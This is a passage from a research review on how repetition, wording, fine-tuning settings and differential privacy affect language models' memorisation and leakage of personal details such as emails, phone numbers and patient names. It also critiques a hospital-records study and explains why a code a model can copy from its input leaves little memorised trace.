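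In a harder test, the researchers looked for information that the training text never stated directly. They planted chat logs in which one speaker had a random username and talked in keeping with an assigned personality, such as a dancer who hates country music. They then asked the models to match usernames to written descriptions of the personalities. Given a username, the models were little better than chance at choosing the right description out of ten. Given a description, they chose the right username at most 34% of the time, for chats with 64 copies. The models had memorised the chats themselves, so repeating a document many times doesn't make everything a reader could infer from it equally easy to extract.

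### Differences between identifiers

In the planted text, every detail in a biography appears near the person's name the same number of times, but the details leaked at different rates.

Occupation was the hardest detail to recover in the choice test. Given the name and nationality, the models chose most details almost perfectly at high counts, but chose the right occupation less than half the time.

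Email addresses were among the easiest details for the models, which could generate them accurately from every kind of prompt, including the name alone. In the choice test, the researchers made the wrong answers look very similar to the right one, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly 86% of the time for highly duplicated biographies. The models may have guessed some of the addresses they generated. Dora Sloan's address, for example, consists of her first name and a common email provider, so knowing her name is enough to guess most of it.

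UUIDs can't be guessed in this way because they are random. The models could generate a UUID when given the full text that preceded it in training, and could also pick it out of a list. When given only the person's name and the start of the relevant sentence, they continued with a generic statement instead. A tester who used only this short prompt would have concluded that the UUID was safe, even though it was recoverable from the weights. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds on what the models memorised.

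A detail's position in the biography explains part of the variation in accuracy. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, accuracy tended to be lower for later details, because a prompt that skips the intervening sentences looks less like the training text. Email addresses and UUIDs were exceptions, even though both come in the second half of the template.

The models could also get some details right without memorising them. Models trained without the planted text could often infer a person's nationality from the name. Models trained with it gave a higher probability to biographies in the zero-copy group than the other models did, because they had learned the template and the usual combinations of details. The fair comparison for a planted biography is therefore a zero-copy biography in the same model.

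### The same facts in different words

Real personal details usually recur in documents that are worded differently, whereas the main Hubble experiment repeats identical biographies. To test the effect of wording, Wei and colleagues trained two further models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. They replaced the identical copies of each biography with differently worded versions written by the language model GPT-4.1 mini, so a biography assigned 64 copies became 64 different texts about the same person. A program checked that every version contained all of the person's details.

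The 8-billion-parameter model still leaked details after training on varied wording. When the prompt contained every detail except one, it chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. When the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on varied wording was more accurate at high counts. A model trained on the same fact in many sentences apparently depends less on any one of them as a cue. The advantage depended on model size, since the researchers could not get the smaller model to generate the details at all after it had trained on varied wording.

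For a developer, counting the exact identifier is more informative here than counting duplicate text. A search for repeated passages would probably miss the 64 versions, but a search for the email address would find them all, because the program ensured that every version included it. Counting the exact identifier would still miss a fact that documents express in different ways, such as a birth date written sometimes in words and sometimes in numbers.

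Training on one wording of a text doesn't always help a model with another wording. The same two models trained on reworded versions of multiple-choice exam questions and did no better than chance on the originals.

### The gap to commercial models

Hubble used about 200,000 hours of GPU time, which is a lot for an academic project, but its models are far smaller than commercial ones. Wei and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as their larger corpus. If only an item's share of the corpus mattered, 16 copies in Hubble's smaller corpus would correspond to 2,400 copies in Llama 3's. But commercial models have many more parameters, which lowers the count at which memorisation begins. Hubble tested only two model sizes and two corpus sizes, so its results don't establish how these effects would balance in a much larger system.

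Because of the cost, the researchers also trained just one model for each combination of settings. Comparisons between counts within a model use many randomly assigned items, but a comparison between two models could also reflect chance differences between training runs. Still, the effects of corpus size and model size went in the same direction for almost all the kinds of planted text.

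## Experiments that repeat contact details during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so each copy of a phone number makes up a larger share of the text. A company that fine-tunes a model on its support emails may have dozens of messages from the same customer. Noor and colleagues studied this by planting email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data at six repetition counts.

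### The experiment

The researchers began with 75,000 training examples for three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing all the personal details in a passage. The third task had 35,000 examples.

They then added 800 canaries, each made from a passage that contains an email address or phone number. The prompt contains an instruction to complete the missing private field and the passage up to that field. The correct answer is the address or number.

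Of these canaries, 200 appeared once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times. The copies add up to 8,450 examples, about a tenth of the final dataset.

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B and three Google models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B and VaultGemma-1B. The suffixes 1B and 2B mean roughly one and two billion parameters. Google had pretrained VaultGemma with DP-SGD to protect the pretraining data.

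Every run made three passes over the data, and the researchers repeated each with three random seeds. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They chose the training settings by task performance and measured leakage only afterwards.

### Leakage at each count

The table gives the share of canaries that each model output under greedy decoding after ordinary training, averaged over the three seeds.

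| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Leakage rose with the number of copies in every model, but some models began leaking after far fewer copies than others. With ten copies, Gemma-2-2B leaked 88.1% of the canaries, Gemma-3-1B leaked 1.1% and VaultGemma leaked none. Model size alone can't explain the difference, since LLaMA-3.2-1B is about as small as Gemma-3-1B but leaked 64.4%.

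Within each of the four models, the count predicted very well which canaries leaked, with an AUROC of about 0.95, calculated from the rates in the table and the group sizes. None of the privacy scores that Noor and colleagues tested exceeded 0.70 under the same training. When the four models are pooled and leakage is predicted from the count alone, the AUROC falls to about 0.88.

However, this design makes it easier to predict memorisation from the count. The canaries all have the same format, and their counts are spread widely between 1 and 50. In a real dataset, most identifiers might occur only once or twice, and they would differ in many other ways.

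The differences between models, including the late rise in the table for Gemma-3-1B and VaultGemma, also depend on the training settings. In a second set of runs, with settings chosen separately for each model, ten copies led to 94% leakage in Gemma-3-1B and 96% in VaultGemma. Gemma-3-1B also leaked 30% of the canaries that appeared only once, although this figure varied widely between seeds.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports high leakage at an even lower count. Researchers mixed 100 fictional customer records with 1,000 maths problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them for six passes. With three copies of each record, or 18 presentations, the model output about 86% of the email addresses. In the other experiment, LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked only 16.4% of its canaries after 15 presentations. The two experiments used different models, datasets and settings, so comparing them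 doesn't show which difference mattered most.

### The same canaries at every count

In the main experiment, each repetition count has its own set of canaries, so the 50-copy group could by chance contain easier phone numbers or more distinctive passages than the one-copy group. Noor and colleagues found no significant difference in length or type between the planted canaries and a set kept out of training, but that check doesn't compare the six groups with one another.

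They therefore ran a further experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using the same 50 canaries at every count and three seeds.

| Copies of each canary | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share extracted | 0 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Of the 50 canaries, 49 were not extracted at a low count but were extracted by 50 copies. This is strong evidence that repetition causes extraction. Each address or number keeps the same length, wording and surrounding passage throughout, so these cannot explain the change.

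The researchers also followed each canary separately within each seed, which gave 150 sequences. In 98% of them, a canary that leaked at one count also leaked at every higher count tested. The rates are close to those for Gemma-2-2B in the main experiment, so differences between the groups of canaries probably had little effect there. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the other three models.

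### Gradient clipping

For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the weight change that example calls for. Gradient clipping limits the gradient's length. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the rule in a form equivalent to this one, where g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length and C is the limit:

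clipped gradient = g ÷ max(1, ‖g‖ ÷ C)

Noor and colleagues set the clipping threshold C to 1, so a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same. An unfamiliar phone number tends to produce a large gradient because it is hard to predict, so clipping plausibly slows its memorisation.

The next table compares ordinary training with clipping alone.

| Model | 10 copies: ordinary / clipped | 20 copies: ordinary / clipped | 50 copies: ordinary / clipped |
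|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.4% / 2.2% | 94.7% / 38.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1% / 40.8% | 94.0% / 93.0% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.1% / 0.3% | 7.7% / 5.7% | 61.7% / 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% / 0% | 6.3% / 0.3% | 45.8% / 45.0% |

Clipping delayed leakage in LLaMA and Gemma-2-2B, but both models had leaked everything by 50 copies. In Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised leakage at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. The increase also appeared when the researchers sampled ten outputs per canary instead of using greedy decoding, so it doesn't depend on the decoding rule.

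Clipping may have helped Gemma-3-1B learn more from the whole dataset, since its accuracy on the sentence task also rose, from 74.6% to 78.3%. But LLaMA's accuracy rose too, even though its leakage fell. A developer who turned on clipping would have to test the model again to find out whether leakage had risen or fallen.

### DP-SGD and its cost

DP-SGD clips each gradient in the same way, sums the clipped gradients across a batch, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. Carlini and colleagues explain that noise on the same scale as the clipping limit masks the effect of any single example. The amount of noise determines ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee.

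With ε set to 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the 800 canaries in 9,600 tests, which covered four models with three seeds each. Sampling ten outputs per canary also produced no leaks. The results were the same with ε set to 3 and 8, at 1, 10 and 50 copies.

In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), models fine-tuned without differential privacy leaked fake phone numbers and addresses that appeared 10 or 100 times in the fine-tuning data, but models fine-tuned with it did not. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports that private fine-tuning prevented memorisation of canaries (planted test strings) in a test that repeated them up to 100 times.

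The protection made the models worse at their tasks. The table shows accuracy on the sentence task, which has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

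VaultGemma did no better than guessing, which suggests another explanation for the absence of leaks. The model may have learned too little from its training data to memorise the phone numbers in it.

The second set of runs, with settings chosen for each model, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. In those runs, Gemma-2-2B scored 79.2% on the sentence task with ε at 5. It returned the exact personal details from a passage 86% of the time, compared with 98% without privacy protection. It had clearly learned the tasks but still leaked no canaries at 1, 10 or 50 copies.

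### How repetition weakens the guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much a single record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. For any outcome, such as the model outputting a particular phone number, the guarantee is:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

Here δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which Noor and colleagues set to 1 in 100,000. With ε at 5, e^ε is about 148. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 billion chance of outputting a random ten-digit phone number that it never trained on. Training on one record with that number can raise the chance to at most about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from δ.

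Each copy counts as a separate record, so the guarantee for a number that appears k times has to cover the removal of k records. Applying the inequality k times multiplies ε by k and makes δ grow even faster. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give the standard conversion:

ε for k copies = k × ε

δ for k copies = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

For the invented phone number, the result is as follows.

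| Copies | ε | Highest chance of output that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 15 | 22% |
| 4 | 20 | No useful limit |
| 50 | 250 | No useful limit |

This conversion is conservative, and Ganesh developed a tighter calculation for DP-SGD. But Ganesh also gives k times the one-record ε as a lower bound on the true ε for k records. Even if ε were only that large and δ did not grow, the guarantee would place no useful limit on this phone number once the data contained five copies of it. Extra passes over the data don't cause this problem, because ε already covers the whole training run.

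The absence of leaks at 50 copies therefore applies only to the models and attacks tested, and Noor and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that extraction is impossible. Each model also had only 80 canaries with 50 copies each, so finding no leaks is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 4%.

Che and colleagues had a similar result with a smaller model, Pythia-410m, and up to eight copies of each canary. They extracted nothing at any privacy level they tried (ε from 0.05 to 16). Without privacy protection, counterfactual memorisation, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.007 at one copy to 0.552 at eight. With protection, it never exceeded 0.006.

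The researchers point out that, at the usual values of ε, the theoretical limit on memorisation is so high that finding no memorisation "tests nothing". The limit was low enough for them to detect a violation in only eight of their 28 private combinations of ε and copy count, and they found none in those eight.

One remedy is to protect each person instead of each record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that people who contribute more records get weaker protection under the usual method. User-level privacy treats all of a person's records as one unit, so the guarantee is equally strong however many records they have. The developer has to know which records belong to whom, which is difficult when a customer's phone number also appears in other people's emails.

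### VaultGemma's pretraining data

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) provide a test of the same weakness in pretraining. They report a guarantee with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. They ran the true-prefix test on about a million training passages, sampled uniformly from different corpora, and detected no memorisation.

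Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, the public dataset used to train GPT-Neo. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, completed the next 50 exactly for 7.6% of the passages. Gemma-2-2B, which Google trained without differential privacy, did so for 10.9%.

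Random sampling apparently missed the text that the guarantee protects least. But Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm whether, or how often, the passages appeared in it. The passages were also general text, so the 7.6% is not a leakage rate for contact details.

In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge the limitation, writing that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many. The guarantee also covers only the pretraining data, so VaultGemma could leak 45.8% of the canaries that Noor and colleagues included 50 times each in the fine-tuning data.

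### Limits of the fine-tuning results

Noor and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In the Hubble experiments, larger models memorised at lower counts, so a larger model's curves might rise earlier. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, could also give different results from LoRA.

The training task probably matters more. Almost half of the original 75,000 examples teach the model to output personal details, and every canary trains it to fill in a missing address or number. If a company trained a model to sort complaints by topic, phone numbers would appear in the input but never in the desired answer. Leakage rates could then be much lower, even if the details were repeated as often.

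Like the main Hubble experiment, this one used identical copies, so its curves may not apply to an address or number that recurs in different sentences. The test prompts also repeated the training text word for word, which few real attackers could do.

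## A study of hospital records that compares individual names

In a January 2026 study, Szep and colleagues used real hospital letters instead of planting identifiers, so names occurred in many contexts and nobody chose how often each one appeared. They compared individual names, not groups, and concluded that "PII frequency is a poor predictor of unintended memorization". The study is the main direct evidence against using frequency to predict which identifiers leak. But the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, mainly because the test counted many names that the model could have guessed.

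### The letters and the training task

The dataset consists of 26,306 discharge summaries that orthopaedic doctors at a Munich university hospital wrote in German between 1996 and 2014. A discharge summary describes the diagnosis, treatment and next steps for the doctor who takes over a patient's care. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 80% of the summaries to write the section on next steps. They replaced any names in that section with placeholders, so names appeared only in the input.

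The researchers found the names using search patterns, a larger language model and manual review. The review showed that when the software missed a name, it had nearly always found the same name elsewhere in a slightly different form. Some counts may therefore be too low, for example if the software found "Dr. T. Müller" but missed "Müller, T.".

Training made between 10 and 25 passes over each of the study's datasets.

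### The frequency result

After training, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens that came before each name, plus the first letter of the name, and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They counted how many times each name turned up in all this output and plotted that number against the name's count in the training letters. The best-fitting straight line was:

extractions = 0.047 × count + 1.124

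According to this line, a name that occurs once is extracted 1.2 times on average, and a name that occurs 100 times is extracted 5.8 times. The R² was 0.237, so the number of occurrences explained less than a quarter of the variation in extractions between names. Szep and colleagues call the relationship very weak, although an R² of 0.237 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.49, which most statisticians would call moderate.

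Names in document headers, such as the department director's, were among the most frequent names in the letters, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made the learning rate about ten times larger.

Szep and colleagues suggest that the text around a name, and the name's usefulness for the task, matter more than how often it appears. For example, a director's name at the top of a letter doesn't help a model plan a patient's wound care. The model leaked far fewer names from a second dataset of 2,553 pathology reports, and they attribute this to the dataset's smaller size and sparser personal details.

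The study doesn't test this explanation. The pathology experiment also used a different task, learning rate and batch size, and any of these could explain the lower leakage. Patients' names are no more useful than the director's for writing a follow-up plan, so usefulness doesn't explain why the model would memorise one and not the other. The researchers conclude in an appendix that the type of task had no direct effect on unintended memorisation. The surrounding text is a more plausible factor, since details that appeared equally often leaked at different rates in the Hubble experiments too.

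The evidence about header names is also limited. Szep and colleagues don't give a leakage rate or a count for these names, or say which two learning rates they compared. They also removed common headers from the letters before training, so it is unclear how often the names in them remained. A higher learning rate might have increased leakage of every kind of name. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models generally memorise more sensitive details at higher learning rates. If the header names remained in large numbers, the example shows that a high count isn't enough to cause memorisation under every training setting.

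### Guesses that count as extractions

Szep and colleagues scored the output in two ways. The strict score counts a success only if the model writes the name that followed the prompt in the training letter. The loose score, which they used for the frequency plot, accepts any name that occurs in the dataset. If the prompt ends in "Patient P" and the correct continuation is "Peter Patientman", the loose score also accepts "Paul Wagner", as long as another letter mentions a Paul Wagner.

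The table compares the original model with five fine-tuned versions that differ only in their random seed. All the models received the first letter of the name.

| Model | Correct names (strict) | Matches with any name (loose) | Different names matched (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25 | 9,638 | 3,974 |
| Seed 42 | 91 | 11,754 | 4,453 |
| Seed 24 | 36 | 10,078 | 3,384 |
| Seed 2431 (used for the plot) | 29 | 6,995 | 2,088 |
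| Seed 4444 | 36 | 7,043 | 3,361 |
| Seed 555 | 36 | 13,307 | 4,915 |

The hospital's letters are private, so the original model had almost certainly never trained on them. Yet it produced 9,638 matches, close to the fine-tuned models' average of 9,835. The model in the frequency plot produced fewer matches than the original. Most of the extractions in the plot could therefore be names that the model would have produced without training on the letters. The plot's R² may largely reflect how well a name's count in the letters predicts how often a small model produces that name without such training.

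There is very little memorisation to predict under the strict score. The plotted model wrote the correct name 29 times, compared with 25 for the original model. Without the first letter as a hint, none of the five fine-tuned models wrote the correct name more than twice.

Guessing could also produce an upward slope without any memorisation. Names common in Germany tend to occur often in the letters, and a model that learned German from the web tends to write them often. The matching rule adds false hits because it accepts names that are 90% similar. Christina Bauer and Christine Bauer differ in one character out of 15, so they would count as the same name.

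Other results in the study also suggest a lot of guessing. In one test, the prompt told the model to recover text from its training data. The fine-tuned model produced 49,315 loose matches, and the original model produced 49,153. Fine-tuning made almost no difference, so the matches more likely came from guessing names or repeating names from the prompt than from memorisation. Szep and colleagues instead take the high totals as a sign that ordinary prefixes underestimate memorisation.

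The results for postcodes are similar. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote the correct postcode 775 times, using only 19 different postcodes. After fine-tuning, it wrote the correct postcode only 30 times. A few local postcodes probably recur throughout the letters, so a model can often be right by guessing one of them.

Earlier work on medical text had the same problem. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) notes that many of the extracted names were also ordinary words, such as "young" and "date", which may have inflated the scores. Researchers have since developed ways to discount guesses, including the cue-controlled tests in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026). A simple correction here would be to subtract the original model's matches for each name before fitting the line. Lukas and colleagues made a similar correction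 before finding their linear trend.

Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the probability the model gave to the correct names. The model may have memorised the names too weakly to affect its output, or it may have learned which kinds of names and titles are typical of these letters. A comparison with names from letters outside the training set would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers compared the models only on the same set of names.

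### Names missing from the plot

The frequency plot almost certainly leaves out the names that the model never wrote. Its vertical axis is logarithmic and starts at 1, so it cannot show a name with zero extractions. The fitted line also appears to exclude them.

An ordinary best-fit line always passes through the average of its data points. Every name in the plot occurs at least once, and the line predicts 1.17 extractions at a count of one, so the average must be at least 1.17. But the plotted model produced only 6,995 matches in total. The recovery prompt matched 18,232 different names, so the letters must contain roughly that many or more. If the plot included them all, the average would be at most:

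6,995 ÷ 18,232 = 0.38

The line can therefore cover only a minority of the names, probably just the 2,088 that this model wrote at least once.

Leaving out the zeros removes the most important comparison, between names that leaked and names that did not. It can also make the effect of frequency look smaller. Suppose that 100 names occur once each in the training text, and that the model writes five of them, once each. The average for this group is 0.05 extractions, but it rises to 1 if the other 95 names are left out. If the model misses mostly rare names, leaving out the zeros raises the average more for rare names than for common ones, which flattens the line on the plot.

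The plot shows how many times the model wrote each name, so its R² measures how well frequency explains that count. The researchers instead write that frequency explains less than 24% of the variance in whether the model memorises and outputs an identifier. If every name in the plot was extracted at least once, the plot contains no information about whether a name leaks.

Fitting a straight line is another limitation. The researchers seem to have fitted it to the raw counts, which range from one to more than 200, so the few most frequent names strongly influence it. If extractions rise quickly at low counts and then level off, a straight line will fit badly even if the count helps predict them. A measure based on ranking, such as AUROC, would avoid this problem.

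The result also comes from a single training run. The total number of matches ranged from 6,995 to 13,307 across five runs that differed only in their random seed, and Szep and colleagues don't give the R² for the other four.

### Whether the model trained on the names

A name's count in the letters is only a good measure of its repetition in training if the model had to predict the name. In fine-tuning, this depends on which tokens the loss covers. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which it covers only the desired output:

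loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, which would be the hospital letter, and the y's are the tokens of the follow-up plan. The model uses the letter to predict the plan, but it is never directly trained to predict the words of the letter. A patient's name could occur 200 times in the letters without the model ever having to predict it. The name could still affect the weights by changing the predicted plan, but this is a much less direct way to learn it.

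If the loss covers the whole text, the model has to predict every name in every letter, as it does in pretraining, so the count would have its usual meaning.

Szep and colleagues don't say which arrangement they used. Their training software supports both, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*. The default loss covers only the output when the input and output are separate fields, but it covers the whole example when that is a single block of text. A low R² would be unsurprising if the loss covered only the output, but would be stronger evidence against frequency as a predictor if it covered everything.

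The placeholders may also have affected the results. Fine-tuning taught the model to write a placeholder where a follow-up plan would contain a name, and the model did the same in its other output. Szep and colleagues counted 1,788 placeholders before fine-tuning and 4,507 afterwards. If the model retained a name but wrote a placeholder instead, the test would have missed it.

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, and their version leaked about 95% of the contact details that it had trained on 60 times (20 copies in three passes). In the hospital experiment, a name that occurs 20 times would have been presented 200 times in ten passes, yet the model almost never wrote the correct name. The clearest difference is that Noor and colleagues put each address or number in the desired output and repeated it in an identical passage. The two experiments also differ in several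 training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that a count from one fine-tuning dataset can be a very poor guide to leakage from another, even with the same original model.

### Group averages and individual identifiers

Even a well-designed test could show a low R² for individual names while the group averages rise steeply with frequency. Suppose a researcher trains a model on 300 identifiers, 100 at each of three frequencies, and records which ones the model leaks.

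| Count | Extracted | Not extracted | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The leakage rate rises tenfold between the first and last groups. To calculate R² for the individual identifiers, give each one a score of 1 if it leaked and 0 if it did not. The average score is 75 ÷ 300, or 0.25, and the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The best prediction from the count is the leakage rate of the identifier's group, and the variance of these predictions is:

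[(0.05 − 0.25)² + (0.20 − 0.25)² + (0.50 − 0.25)²] ÷ 3 = 0.035

R² = 0.035 ÷ 0.1875 = 0.19

The count therefore accounts for about 19% of the variation in which identifiers leaked. Most of the variation is within the groups. In the last group, for example, all 100 identifiers have the same count, but 50 of them leaked and the rest did not.

The AUROC looks more favourable. Pairing each of the 75 extracted identifiers with each of the 225 others gives 16,875 pairs. The extracted identifier has the higher count in 10,650 of them, and the counts are equal in 4,575. With ties counting as half:

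AUROC = (10,650 + 2,287.5) ÷ 16,875 = 0.77

An R² near 0.2 for individuals is therefore compatible with the rising averages in studies of duplicated text.

A low R² also doesn't prove that some other property of the identifiers would predict leakage better. Suppose every identifier in a group had the same chance of leaking, and random differences between training runs decided which ones did. No other property would then predict leakage better than the count, and the R² would still be about 0.19. To support their hypothesis, Szep and colleagues would need to show that context or usefulness predicts leakage among names with equal counts.

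### What "poor predictor" means

In the invented example, the count poorly predicts whether any one identifier will leak, but it would still help an auditor who has time to check only 100. Checking the most frequent group would find 50 leaks, compared with about 25 for a random selection.

The hospital data likewise give no reason to think that repetition is harmless. The fitted line rises about fivefold between counts of 1 and 100, although guessing may explain some or all of the rise. The data also don't show that rare names are safe. The plot apparently leaves out names with no extractions, so it can't give a leakage rate at any count.

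Noor and colleagues cite the same study for an apparently opposite conclusion, writing that it "confirms that frequency matters" when sensitive information enters a model during fine-tuning. The two descriptions don't strictly conflict, because the same data can have an upward slope and a low R². But "confirms" is too strong, because Szep and colleagues observed the names' counts without changing them, and the number of matches was about the same before and after fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues' own experiments with planted canaries are better evidence that repetition causes leakage in fine-tuning.

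## Experiments that hold the count fixed and change something else

Experiments with planted data mostly vary the count and keep other conditions the same. In an October 2026 study, Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI also ran experiments that gave canaries equal counts and varied other conditions: whether the model could copy the secret from its input, when the secret appeared in training, how far apart its appearances were, and which other canaries the data contained. Each of these affected how strongly the models memorised the secret, and some had more effect than large differences in the count.

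### How the OpenAI experiments worked

The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that pair an input with a desired output, and computed the loss only on the output. Every canary has its secret in the output, so the model always trains on producing the secret.

In one task, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learns to label bank customers' questions by topic. A canary is an ordinary question with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code added, and the desired output contains the label, the name and the code. In another task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, learns to locate buttons and other items in screenshots. A canary in this task is a screenshot with a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, and the desired output types that code into a search field.

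Training makes one pass over about 10,000 examples, so the number of times a canary appears in the data equals the number of times the model sees it. Canaries replace ordinary examples, which keeps the total number of examples fixed. Fine-tuning still improved the models at their tasks. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 56% to at least 91%.

To measure memorisation, the researchers removed the code from the input and calculated its exposure, which has a maximum of 13.29 for four-digit codes. They ranked each longer code against 19,999 alternatives, so its maximum exposure was 14.29. In both tasks, the canaries' codes had a median exposure of about 1 in models that had not trained on the canaries.

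### Secrets the model can copy

Showing the code in the training input made the largest difference. The table includes a third task, in which Qwen3-14B answers questions about financial tables.

| Model | Median exposure, code visible in training | Median exposure, code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (the maximum) after 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 (the maximum) after 4 |
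| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 (the maximum) after 32 |

In every row, the visible codes appeared far more often than the hidden ones, but their memorisation stayed close to the level of codes the model had never trained on. Ranking the two groups by count would give the wrong order of memorisation in all three rows. These models had to output the code every time, unlike the model in the hospital study, which may never have had to predict the names.

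The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy them from the input. When the input contained a different code, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new code every time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91% of the time. If the researchers had tested only with the original inputs, the models would have output the right codes and appeared to have memorised them.

### A possible explanation

The way training adjusts a model's predictions suggests why a visible code leaves so little trace. A model gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for how the loss responds to a small change in a token's score. For the correct token, with probability p, it is:

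training signal = p − 1

A negative value means that training will raise the score, and a value near zero means that it will barely change it.

Suppose the next token is the first digit of a hidden code. At first the model gives each of the ten digits about the same probability, so p is about 0.1 and the signal is −0.9, which raises the correct digit's score strongly. Only the surrounding details, such as the customer's name, identify this particular code, so the weights come to link those details to the digit. Further appearances of the code strengthen the link until p is close to 1.

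If the code is visible, a model that can already copy might give the digit a probability of 0.99 at its first appearance. The signal is then −0.01, a ninetieth as large. Copying has removed nearly all the error, so training does little to link the digit to the customer's name. The signal is just as small at the sixty-fourth appearance, so repetition adds very little.

This is an interpretation, because Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure the training signal. It does fit their finding that two smaller Qwen models could copy all 256 test codes before any fine-tuning. The researchers also suggest that a model with random initial weights might memorise even visible secrets, since it wouldn't yet know how to copy. Training such a model would be a good test of the explanation.

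Theoretical work points the same way. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analysed a simplified model that can take an answer either from its input or from its weights:

prediction = α × (answer from the weights) + (1 − α) × (answer from the input)

They show that training moves α towards whichever source has made smaller errors. A visible code makes the input almost perfectly reliable, so also using the weights would not reduce the errors.

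Fine-tuning can weaken the preference for copying, however. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano on questions about where certain people live, with no answer in the input. When a prompt then said that one of these people lived in a different city, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city anyway, whereas the original model always used the one in the prompt.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a loosely similar effect on behaviour. If a prompt already brings out a trait during training, the model is less likely to learn the trait as a general tendency.

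### Codes the model has to decode

Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained models on inputs that contained the code in a disguised form. One disguise, the chained-fruit code, uses ten fruits to stand for the digits 0 to 9. The first fruit gives the first digit, and each later fruit gives the sum of a digit and the one before it, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The code 2893 therefore becomes:

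2, 2 + 8 → 0, 8 + 9 → 7, 9 + 3 → 2

cherry, apple, kiwi, cherry

The screenshot task used a version with 32 fruits, one for each letter or number in the codes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after each canary had appeared four times. The instructions explained how to decode every disguise.

| What the training screenshot showed | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| The code itself | 1.2 |
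| One fruit for each character | 1.7 |
| Binary digits | 6.2 |
| Chained fruits | 6.9 |
| No code | 14.3 |

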